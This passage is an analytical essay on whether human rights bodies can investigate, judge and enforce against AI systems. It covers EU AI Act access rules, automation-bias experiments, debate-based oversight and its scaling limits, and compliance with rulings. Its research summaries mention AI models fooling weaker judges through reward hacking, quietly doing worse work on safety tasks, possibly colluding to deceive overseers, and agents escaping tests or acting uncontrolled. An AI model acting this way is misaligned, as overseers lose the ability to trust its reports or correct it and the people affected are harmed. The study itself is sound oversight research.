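All of this assumes that investigators can get the evidence. Under Article 77 of the EU's AI Act, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, have a new way to get it once their government has officially listed them. When such a body needs to know how a high-risk AI system works, it can demand any documentation that the Act requires, in a language and format it can use. If the documents don't settle whether someone has violated people's rights, it can ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, to organise a technical test and to involve the body closely.

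The Act lists systems that decide who gets public benefits as high-risk, so Article 77 could apply to Lena's agency. Without waiting for her to complain, an equality body could ask for the agency's assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights and then request a test, perhaps with invented claimants. A treaty body has no comparable power.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 77 applies from August 2, 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the main duties for uses such as welfare and hiring until December 2027. Until those duties take effect, a rights body may be entitled to read documents that might not exist, because no one has been required to write them.

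The Act also leaves gaps after that date. Its definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, which probably excludes Robodebt's averaging and might exclude the matching rule that stopped Lena's payments. Suppliers have to keep their technical documentation for ten years, but the agency may be able to delete the system's automatic logs after six months. Lena's case took three years to reach her country's highest court, so unless someone ordered the agency to preserve the logs at the start, the judges might have documentation of how the software was supposed to work but no record of what it did in her case.

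Article 77 also covers only the listed uses. It would not have let an equality body look into the tests OpenAI was running in July, because a developer's internal experiments are not on the list.

For now, outsiders see that kind of evidence mainly when a company chooses to give them access. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access, including to private data and the confidential version of a report on the risks of Anthropic's models. METR was trying to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is not a human rights question, but the terms it worked under show what a rights investigator might face.

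Anthropic could redact any non-public information before METR published, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

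The access did change what the public learned. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, reports that the confidential version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which nobody outside could have worked out from the public version.

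California's attorney general had the legal power to demand evidence and says he received very little, while METR had no such power and saw a great deal, on condition that it kept most of the best evidence confidential. A human rights court would struggle with either result. It has to give reasons that both sides can challenge, and it can't do that with evidence one side has never seen. Some national courts handle secret evidence in closed hearings, where a lawyer with security clearance argues for the excluded person. That is a poor substitute for an open hearing, but it would serve Lena better than a company's assurance that an evaluator had looked at the file.

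Some questions remained unresolved even with wide access. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation, and the specialists at METR and Anthropic who had seen it remained significantly uncertain about it.

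## Whether officials can judge systems more capable than themselves

The METR and Anthropic specialists who remained uncertain knew the subject well and had the evidence. An official who reviews decisions at Lena's benefits agency has neither advantage. She might get a file, a recommendation to stop someone's payments and ten minutes to decide. Human rights procedures depend on her, or a judge after her, being able to tell whether the recommendation is right.

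Researchers have tested versions of this assumption on bankers, recruiters, doctors and members of the public. None of the experiments below involved human rights officials or an AI system far more capable than its overseers at everything, so they are at best a rough guide.

### What European law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it (Bauer 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). She must also stay alert to automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine. The agency that uses the system has to pick someone with the competence, training and authority to do this.

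Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that a regulator can check whether the agency appointed a reviewer and trained her, but not whether she would notice a mistake. Her ability to notice mistakes is also likely to fade if the system is good, because she would get very little practice at disagreeing with a system that is right, say, 199 times out of 200.

Before the Act, the EU's Court of Justice had linked the fairness of automated decisions to human intervention, according to *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness. Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human oversight can do harm. If people cannot catch an algorithm's errors, he wrote, requiring them to try gives governments a false sense of security and lets agencies avoid blame for flawed software. Green was writing before ChatGPT was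 released, about much simpler systems.

### Recruiters and lenders with biased advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to train AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" version used neither.

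Next, 1,411 recruiters and bankers each picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the person they picked had done well. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The team told them which version they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one and rated the two as equally fair, but those who used the generic AI chose fewer Italians. The effect on women is less clear, because the full report and the team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe it differently. German professionals who used the fair AI still favoured Germans.

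Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, the bankers agreed with it only 55% of the time. Bankers with the generic AI got back 110 units for every 100 they lent, almost the same as bankers with no AI. If they had always followed its advice, they would have got back 120. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to follow the AI "algorithm aversion", the opposite of automation bias.

The professionals who said afterwards that they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than those who said they hadn't. An ombudsman who asks benefits officials whether they used their own judgement should therefore probably not put much weight on the answers.

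The task was unusual, since few recruiters hire strangers to do arithmetic. The experiment also had no separate group of applicants for a final test of the AI, so the AI's advantage over the professionals may be overstated. The AI was a simple statistical model that could only show a grade for each of an applicant's traits. It could not respond to objections, so the experiment provides little evidence about how officials would judge a system that can explain itself fluently.

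### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Radiologists made the opposite mistake in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, along with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

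When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists were still wrong more than half the time.

If the officials at Lena's agency did as well as those experienced radiologists, they would restore payments to 4,550 of the 10,000 people whose payments the system wrongly stopped. The other 5,450 would lose their income despite human review. If the officials did only as well as the least experienced radiologists, about 8,000 people would lose their income. The agency could still report that its officials and its software agreed on nearly every file, and that nearly every decision was correct.

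Real systems may be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, and the radiologists might have become warier after a few weeks with a bad product. But other studies had similar results. Bauer cites a randomised trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure is a share of their errors, so it doesn't show whether the AI made them less accurate overall. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes another randomised study, in which physicians deferred to a modern language model even when it was wrong.

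Warnings do not seem to be enough to stop people from following a system's bad advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another medical review, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

So the doctors trusted the machine too much and the bankers too little. I doubt that these are really different problems.

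In both cases people struggled to tell which advice was wrong, and people who can't tell will reject good advice along with the bad if they become more sceptical. This is a serious difficulty for Article 14, which calls for alertness when reviewers lack a way to identify bad advice. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of its experiment, concludes that oversight should shift from individual reviewers to a wider system that keeps checking the results.

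Regulators could at least measure how good the reviewers are. An agency could plant wrong decisions among real ones and count how many its officials catch. An official who catches 20 out of 100 is not providing the oversight that Article 14 describes, even if she has completed the required training.

### How debate is supposed to work

Planting mistakes works only if someone knows the right answer. For cases where no human does, researchers have tried using AI to help the weaker judge, an approach called scalable oversight. Its best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018.

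Suppose a judge wants to know whether Lena's income rose in March. The judge has two copies of an AI model defend opposite answers. The first points to wages on a tax record under Lena's name. The second replies that the worker on that record was born in a different year from Lena. The first then has to explain the mismatch or find better evidence. After a few rounds, the judge decides which copy was right. If developers are using debate to train the model, they reward the winner, and over many thousands of debates the model learns which arguments win.

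The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. If they are, the judge doesn't have to understand the benefits system, because the debaters have narrowed the argument to one date on one form, which she can check herself. But a false argument might be so long or technical that nobody can find the flaw in time. The judge might also prefer the more confident speaker.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from only one AI, which argues for one answer, right or wrong. Lena's judge would be in much the same position if the agency were the only side that could afford an expert.

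The early results were mixed. In a 2023 experiment where debaters could read a story hidden from the judge, debate beat consultancy when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, debate succeeded with AI debaters in another team's experiment, which also used a hidden text. That same year, a Google DeepMind team let judges see everything the debaters saw, and judges no longer reliably did better with debate than alone.

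*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the early gains from debate came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping her to reason. That would still be useful to a treaty body, which never sees an agency's logs, but only if someone gave the debaters those logs.

### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight holds up when the overseer falls further behind. They borrowed Elo ratings from chess, which turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning:

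overseer's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against a system with an equal rating, and about a one in eleven chance when rated 400 points lower in the game they are playing.

The team had AI models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it, and used the results to estimate how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability. They then modelled a chain in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. The chain holds only if every link does, so three links that each have an 80% chance of holding give the whole chain a 51% chance. The estimates below use whatever number of links works best.

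| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success when the target is 400 points ahead in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a trap hidden in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate appears to do far better than the other three games, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. In all four games, the overseer's odds of success generally get worse as the capability gap between overseer and system grows.

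In debates on three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. If that holds for future models, improving the judge is worthwhile. In the code game, by contrast, attackers gained more from extra ability than inspectors did, mainly because stronger models more often wrote traps that worked.

I wouldn't read 9.4% as the chance that a regulator could contain a real AI system. Engels and colleagues fitted straight lines to the results of simplified games, every overseer was an AI, and the opponents misbehaved because the researchers told them to. They measured general ability with a public leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer. The trend is still a warning for any institution that hopes to use a much weaker model on its own computers to audit a leading company's system.

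### People as judges of an AI debate

The best recent evidence on human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for five versions of an experiment covering ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well. About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. For instance, someone who thought supersonic aircraft had never existed might have to decide whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only supported early research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

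The share of judges who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% before reading the debate to 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy did not help, with 51.3% right before and 48.8% after. This supports the old practice of hearing both sides and suggests that an official who gets all her explanations from the agency's own AI may learn nothing from them.

But 57.6% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. It is too low for a court, because it means getting more than two in five simple factual questions wrong. Judges who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident.

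Groups did better than individuals when they voted. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the case did not improve accuracy further, and neither did adding two AI models to the discussion. UN committees usually try to reach consensus through discussion. The evidence is thin, but it suggests their members might do well to write down their views before the meeting.

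Debate helped the AI judges much less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may have been due to chance. Both models started out much more accurate than the people, probably because their training data included many of the facts.

The questions were short, and each had two possible answers, only one of them right. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them. A human rights complaint can run to hundreds of pages, and several answers may be partly right.

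### When debate fails

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. They used coding problems and visual logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can check. One AI proposed a solution, a second agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct.

Debate beat consultancy in three of the five model pairings tested. In one of these, the judge could solve only an eighth of the puzzles on its own, while the debater could solve nearly two thirds. Debate still raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 14 points out of 100.

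In the successful pairings of AI models, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic, summarising the critic's view as if it were testimony. Human judges do something similar when they cite the expert they found more impressive, so the finding deserves some attention from courts, even though it comes from five pairings.

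A single critique produced nearly all the improvement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. That makes the method practical for an ombudsman. One AI could write a short objection to each decision to stop someone's benefits, and an official could check the objection against the file. Checking would take officials' time, so the staffing problem would remain.

Judging gets harder when developers train models to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, and its marks rose while more of its answers were wrong. When a critic argued against the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training with the correct answers reached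 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap between training without an opponent and training with the correct answers.

Without a word limit, the critic then wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every argument, even when the solution was correct. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also cut short some explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches players to fool the judge unless developers restrict what the players can do.

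The trick was detectable because maths problems have known answers. If a human rights court trained a model to argue cases before it, there would be no known answers to show whether the judges were ruling correctly or just being worn down.

### Whether the helper is really helping

All these methods depend on AI doing its assigned work properly. In 2026, models have sometimes done worse work on safety tasks without disclosing it. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

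For an ombudsman, the most likely problem is an incomplete report that looks complete. Suppose she asks a model to search the agency's records for wrongly stopped payments, and it finds 40. She has no way of knowing whether it missed one or several hundred. A second model is worth using because it might find more, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive a judge instead of exposing each other.

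An official could test an AI model that helps her investigate by hiding 100 known errors in the records it checks, as her agency does to test its officials. She could then hide 100 errors of the same kinds in a file about an AI company. If the model finds 95 errors in the first test but only 60 in the second, she should not use it to investigate AI companies. A very capable model might recognise the planted errors, just as a benefits system might recognise invented claimants, so passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it.

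### How courts judge surgeons

The main reply to these worries is that judges have never needed to match the expertise of the people they judge. A judge who could not remove an appendix can still decide whether a surgeon did it negligently. She can hear from another surgeon, rely on rules about which side must prove what, and look at what happened to the patient. Courts judge the work of engineers and accountants in the same way, mostly successfully.

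It's a good reply, and I think it rescues quite a lot.

Hearing from rival experts is the safeguard that weakens most when the experts are AI systems. Two surgeons trained in different hospitals may make different mistakes, but two copies of one model will often make the same one. Carro and colleagues saw this when they formed panels of three AI judges from a single model and gave some of the judges a false belief. A judge that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one that alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven drawn from different models, judges were more likely to move towards the truth than away from it. A court should therefore want AI experts from different developers, though even those may share some mistakes.

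An AI expert that lies does not risk a licence, a reputation or a prosecution for perjury, as a human expert does, although its developer might lose customers.

On the other hand, an AI serving as an expert witness is easier to test than a human expert. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether anyone had tested an expert's method and how often it goes wrong. Few surgeons could give an error rate for their opinions. A court could test an AI on a thousand problems with known answers in an afternoon and learn its error rate on those problems, though not on the new problem in the case.

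Nobody knows how far the analogy holds. A surgeon knows more than the judge but thinks at about the same speed, and a colleague could explain the operation to the court in a morning. If a system's reasons take a specialist six months to follow, a rival expert can tell the judge that they are wrong but may not be able to show her why. Without that explanation, she would again have to choose the more convincing speaker.

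### Making the agency prove it

Rules about the burden of proof work better because they can be applied even when nobody understands the system, as the Dutch ruling on SyRI showed. The European Court of Human Rights has a similar rule for injuries in custody. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), it repeated that if someone is healthy when the police detain him and injured when they release him, the state has to give a plausible explanation, so the judges do not have to work out what happened in the cell.

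A capable AI could cause trouble for rules that depend on whether a government's explanation is plausible. These rules were made for governments that say nothing or give a poor explanation, as Honduras did about Manfredo Velásquez. A ministry with a very good model could send the court four hundred pages of plausible explanation by the next morning, and the officials who signed it might sincerely believe it.

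Judges should therefore ask for a demonstration as well as an explanation. Lena's judge could order the agency to run her March file again with the other woman's wages removed. If the system now keeps paying, those wages caused it to stop, even if the four hundred pages give another reason. The judge could understand this result without help, though the agency would need to have kept that month's version of the software, and someone independent would have to watch the test.

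### What results alone can settle

Judges can answer some rights questions without knowing how a system works. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered why so many Roma children were in special schools for pupils with learning difficulties. The families could not prove that any official had meant to discriminate. But the Court accepted statistics showing that a disproportionate number of Roma children were placed in these schools, and required the government to justify the difference, which it failed to do. Judges could treat a benefits algorithm the same way.

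| Question | Can results settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did the agency pay Lena what the law promised her? | Yes, if the rule is clear, since anyone can redo the sum |
| Did it let her object before it stopped the money? | Yes, from the dates on the letters |
| Does its system put disabled applicants at a disadvantage? | Partly. A gap obliges the agency to explain itself, and the explanation may be good |
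| Did it cut her off because she had criticised a minister? | Rarely in a single case, though a comparison of many critics with similar claimants could show a pattern |
| Was it fair to cut her benefit to save public money? | No. A judge has to weigh the reasons |
| Will an asylum seeker face torture if the state deports him? | No. The result comes too late to help him |

Anyone who judges AI by its results should examine the decisions people make with it, not just the software. German professionals who used the Joint Research Centre's fair AI, which ignored nationality, went on preferring Germans. An equality body that tested only the AI would have missed this. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the experts and policymakers they consulted wanted regulators to measure what people and AI decide together, which is also what matters to the person they turn down.

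A system's past results are least useful for judging it where people have a legal right to reasons. A court that rejects an appeal has to explain why, and saying that its system is right 99% of the time does not explain the decision. Nor would that figure justify restricting rights such as privacy and free expression, which a state may limit only with a good enough justification.

Lena's case is fairly easy to judge. A judge can compare two dates of birth and see that the agency mistook her for someone else, even if nobody in the courtroom can say how the software picks its matches. A claimant would have a much harder time if a very capable system turned her down after weighing forty accurate facts about her, because she would need a judge who could say whether the weighing was fair.

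## Whether a finding still changes what happens

Even a judge who could say whether that weighing was fair could only issue a ruling. Someone at the agency would then have to pay the claimant and correct the software. Human rights procedures assume this will happen because the people in charge have votes, careers or money to lose. Researchers and international officials have measured how often human violators comply, which gives a baseline for judging what very capable AI would change.

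### How often governments comply

If Lena won at the European Court of Human Rights, the Committee of Ministers would keep her case open until her government had paid her and dealt with the cause. At the end of 2025 the Committee had 3,889 open cases against the Council of Europe's 46 member states, according to Aravot's *Armenia examined in the new annual report* (2026), which reprints the official press release. It took on 921 cases that year and closed 949, including 194 "leading" cases, 20% more than in 2024. Leading cases often require a new law or practice to prevent the same violation from happening again.

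Some of these closures reflect a real change in behaviour. The Committee closed a case about a failed investigation into a death in Cyprus only after a different unit had reopened the investigation and kept the family informed, according to Politis' *Cases Against Cyprus at Strasbourg Triple in a Year* (2026). But the Court ruled in *Cyprus v. Turkey* in 2001, and ministers were still discussing the missing people and lost homes from that case in 2025. More than 500 leading cases have been open for over five years. That is roughly two in five of the 1,149 leading cases that Scottish Legal News' *Council of Europe* reported as open at the end of 2024.

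These figures exclude Russia, which the Council of Europe expelled in 2022. Russia accounts for almost 44% of the Committee's caseload, or about 3,000 further cases, and owes over €3 billion, according to the Council of Europe's *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions* (2026). A member state can also refuse to comply. In 2019 the Court ordered Türkiye to release Osman Kavala, a philanthropist whom the Turkish authorities had jailed to silence him. The Committee discussed his case at every one of its regular and human rights meetings in 2025, but he stayed in prison.

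States comply with UN committees' decisions less often than with the European Court's, as one would expect, since the committees' decisions are not binding. OpenGlobalRights' *Compliance with UN treaty body decisions* describes a study of more than 1,400 decisions from 1979 to 2019 in which a committee had found a violation. States complied with between 19% and 39% of them, depending partly on whether partial compliance counts. Other researchers have found compliance rates of 50–60% for the European system and 14% for the Inter-American Court. The Inter-American figure understates how much states do, because that court tends to order several remedies at once and a case does not count as full compliance until all of them are complete.

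The trend in compliance is unclear. The Open Society Justice Initiative (2011) put compliance with the Human Rights Committee's decisions at 12–15%, down from about 30% in 1999. The longer study, which covers more committees and uses a different method, found that compliance recovered in the early 2010s and then levelled off at about 40%.

After a UN decision, states were less likely to pay compensation than to provide any other remedy, probably because the committees rarely say how much to pay. Lena should therefore ask the committee to name a sum. Her chances would also depend on where she lives, because states with a competent and independent civil service complied more often and faster, especially where campaigners were free to put pressure on the government. Switzerland, Uruguay and Sierra Leone were all among the states that complied best, so wealth does not fully explain the differences.

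### Whether treaties improve anyone's behaviour

Compliance rates cover only people who brought a case and won. Political scientists have argued for twenty years about whether human rights treaties make governments treat everyone else better.

In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui compared how many human rights treaties governments had ratified with ratings of how much they tortured, killed and jailed people between 1976 and 1999. Governments that had ratified more treaties were no less repressive, and some were more so. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui thought many had signed for show, since signing was easy and deflected criticism. But countries whose citizens belonged to more international campaign groups had better records. They argued that treaties help indirectly, because campaigners can use them to hold governments to their promises.

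The law professor Eric Posner was more pessimistic. In *The Twilight of Human Rights Law* (2014), he reviewed the statistical studies and the historical record and found little evidence that the treaties had done much. He argued that they contain so many vague rights that no government has the resources to honour them all, so a government can defend almost any failure as a choice of priorities. Other governments seldom punish these failures, because they lose trade and allies when they impose sanctions. Posner would rather put the effort into foreign aid with measurable results.

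Beth Simmons reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She studied the treaties one at a time, using statistical methods meant to account for differences between governments that ratify a treaty and those that don't. She added case studies, including torture in Chile and Israel. Ratification helped most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. Simmons argues that a treaty can put an issue on the national agenda, give people grounds to sue and encourage them to organise. In her view, people in a stable democracy need this less, and people in a dictatorship have little chance to use it.

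Simmons and Cosette Creamer then examined the reports that governments send to treaty bodies. *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020) found that repeated participation in these reviews is associated with better treatment of people. Creamer and Simmons suggest that officials learn from preparing the reports and come to accept the standards, that campaigners and journalists use the reviews, and that the committees' comments gradually clarify the law.

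Part of this disagreement is about measurement. Ratings of repression are usually based on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, whose staff have become better at finding abuses and stricter about what they count. A country whose behavior stayed the same could therefore seem to get worse after ratifying a treaty. When Christopher Fariss corrected for this in 2014, he found that countries that had ratified the convention against torture treated people better. His correction weakens the earlier finding considerably, though it can't prove that the treaty caused the difference.

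Even so, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui agree with Simmons that change comes from people inside the country who have some way to put pressure on their government. The compliance study also suggests this. A finding helps those people press their government, and it achieves much less where they are weak.

### Who would feel the pressure

That makes it possible to ask of each route whether anybody at the other end would react.

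| Route | A government that uses AI | A company that develops AI | An agent nobody controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic courts | Yes, if officials carry out the order | Yes, where it has assets or staff | Only through the companies whose services it uses |
| Elections and protest | Yes, in democracies | Only by way of new laws | No |
| Reputation | Yes, but unevenly | Yes, with customers, staff and investors | No |
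| Aid, trade and contracts | Yes, if it depends on them | Yes, through public contracts | Only by blocking its payments |
| Regular reports to a UN committee | Yes, if people prepare them | No, since only states report | No |

The existing research applies most directly to a government that uses AI. If the gradual disempowerment argument is right, findings would have less effect through elections and protest as the government came to need its people less.

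If Creamer and Simmons are right, much of the value of reporting comes from preparing the report, because an official who has to find out how many benefits the software stopped may be shocked by the answer. If AI wrote the report instead, nobody in the ministry would learn anything. Committees could partly prevent this by having the officials who run the system answer questions in person and without notes.

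Companies need closer attention, because rights bodies have much less experience with them and the evidence is recent.

### The letter that Türk sent

On September 14, 2026, a week after promising to write, Türk published an open letter to states and AI developers. He called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He wanted countries that host the leading companies to verify what those companies' systems can do, and to make the companies report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence.

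Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluation of AI models, more coordination between companies and cooperation between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with it. Türk welcomed the essay, so the companies had already accepted part of what he wanted. But their agreement is weak evidence about whether a UN official can influence them, because they were agreeing with a competitor and his letter had not yet come out.

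Later that month, the industry's leaders joined President Trump's self-regulation plan, which was closer to what Türk had warned against. Daily Sabah's *Top tech CEOs agree to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the plan as a voluntary accord. In November, Türk told a summit in Geneva that he had written to the companies, and complained that there were still no common rules to pace or steer AI. Kitson's account of the speech, *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (2026), mentions no replies.

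Companies may be more likely to answer a narrower question. On May 5, Amnesty International asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the human rights risks of military uses of their models, for research it was about to publish. OpenAI answered within a week, but Anthropic had not answered by the time Amnesty published. UN experts also get replies to about half of the letters they send to governments and others, though two letters are too few for a reliable comparison.

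Reputation seems to encourage companies to publish principles more than results. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* found that 38% of major technology companies publish ethical principles for AI, and that none disclose the results of their human rights impact assessments. Türk could ask each company how many times its agents have got out of a test, and publish a list of who answered. A letter would probably achieve little, since the more than 80 incidents at OpenAI came out because a state attorney general was investigating the company. Still, journalists could report that a company didn't answer a specific question more easily than they could report its silence about AI safety in general.

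### Fines, blocks and settlements

Companies react more reliably when a regulator or judge can reach something they want to keep.

Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition, had little to lose when European regulators ruled against it. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have together fined it about €90 million for collecting people's photographs from the internet. Clearview answered that it has no place of business in the EU and that EU privacy law doesn't apply to it. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, saying they had ignored the regulators. The managers might take this more seriously than the fines, since they could face arrest when they travel.

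In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, to make sexualised pictures of real women and of children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. Within days X announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people, and Indonesia and Malaysia later restored access. X's response was very fast by the standards of human rights law, but so many governments and newspapers were criticising the company that nobody can say how much the blocks contributed.

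Large damages can also change what a company does. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and to destroy the files. American copyright law sets damages for each work, from $750 up to $150,000 if the copying was deliberate. The case covered about 480,000 works, so Anthropic faced possible damages of between $360 million and $72 billion. The authors also sued as a group, so no one had to pay for a lawsuit over a single book.

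Lena has neither advantage. If her country's law set damages of even €1,000 for each benefit wrongly stopped and let claimants sue together, the 10,000 people the system confused with someone else could claim €10 million. That would give the agency a strong reason to check its software. Parliament would have to pass such a law, because no human rights body can set damages in advance.

The companies' home governments may also side with them. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to its public data. Later that month the United States imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the law behind the fine, and on four campaigners.

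### What the Council of Europe's AI convention would add

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first treaty on AI and human rights meant to bind states. It would help people like Lena mainly by improving their chance of winning. Governments that join must make sure that AI systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented, that the people affected can get enough information to contest a decision, and that they have somewhere to complain. Each government must also name at least one body with the independence, powers, expertise and money to oversee compliance, and consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

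The convention has wide exceptions. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A government can either apply the convention's main duties to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Research on unreleased systems is exempt unless the testing could interfere with human rights. OpenAI's tests in July arguably could have interfered with those rights, given what the agents did once they got out.

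The convention creates no court. Governments report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, so enforcement would depend on much the same pressure as in the UN's reporting system.

By the end of 2025 the convention had not entered into force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it still lacked them, although the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan had all signed. Signing commits a government to little more than not undermining the treaty. Lena could ask a judge to interpret her existing rights in light of the convention, but she could not sue under it.

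### Leverage that needs no cooperation

None of this would influence the agent that altered Lena's record if nobody controls it. But the agent has to run on a computer, which somebody usually sells, hosts or powers. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up about 500 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in four bits. It needs at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which is more than most people have at home. Smaller models need only one chip or a laptop. For now, the most capable agents are the easiest to deprive of hardware, though this will change as models become cheaper to run.

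A few companies control the supply of new chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and Nvidia in California designs the most widely used AI chips. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. Such controls can slow the training of powerful models, but they don't affect an agent that is already running, because chips keep working for years after the sale.

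A hosting company can act much faster, by switching off a customer's servers. According to Kitson, Türk complained in November that five companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. He was right to worry about their power, but this concentration also means that a few phone calls could reach the owners of most of the machines able to run a very capable agent.

Microsoft used this power against a government in September 2025, when it cut off some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. No court or UN body had ordered Microsoft to act. The unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon, so one host's refusal has limited effect if another will accept the customer.

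Courts can use the same leverage when they can't reach the culprit. In May 2025 a US court let Microsoft seize or block about 2,300 internet domains that criminals were using to run Lumma, a program that steals passwords. Its main developer was in Russia, but the companies that managed the domains were within reach of American and other authorities. Lumma was active again within weeks. An AI agent able to rent new servers for itself might be back within hours, so a court's order would need to cover replacements too, and someone would have to keep looking for them.

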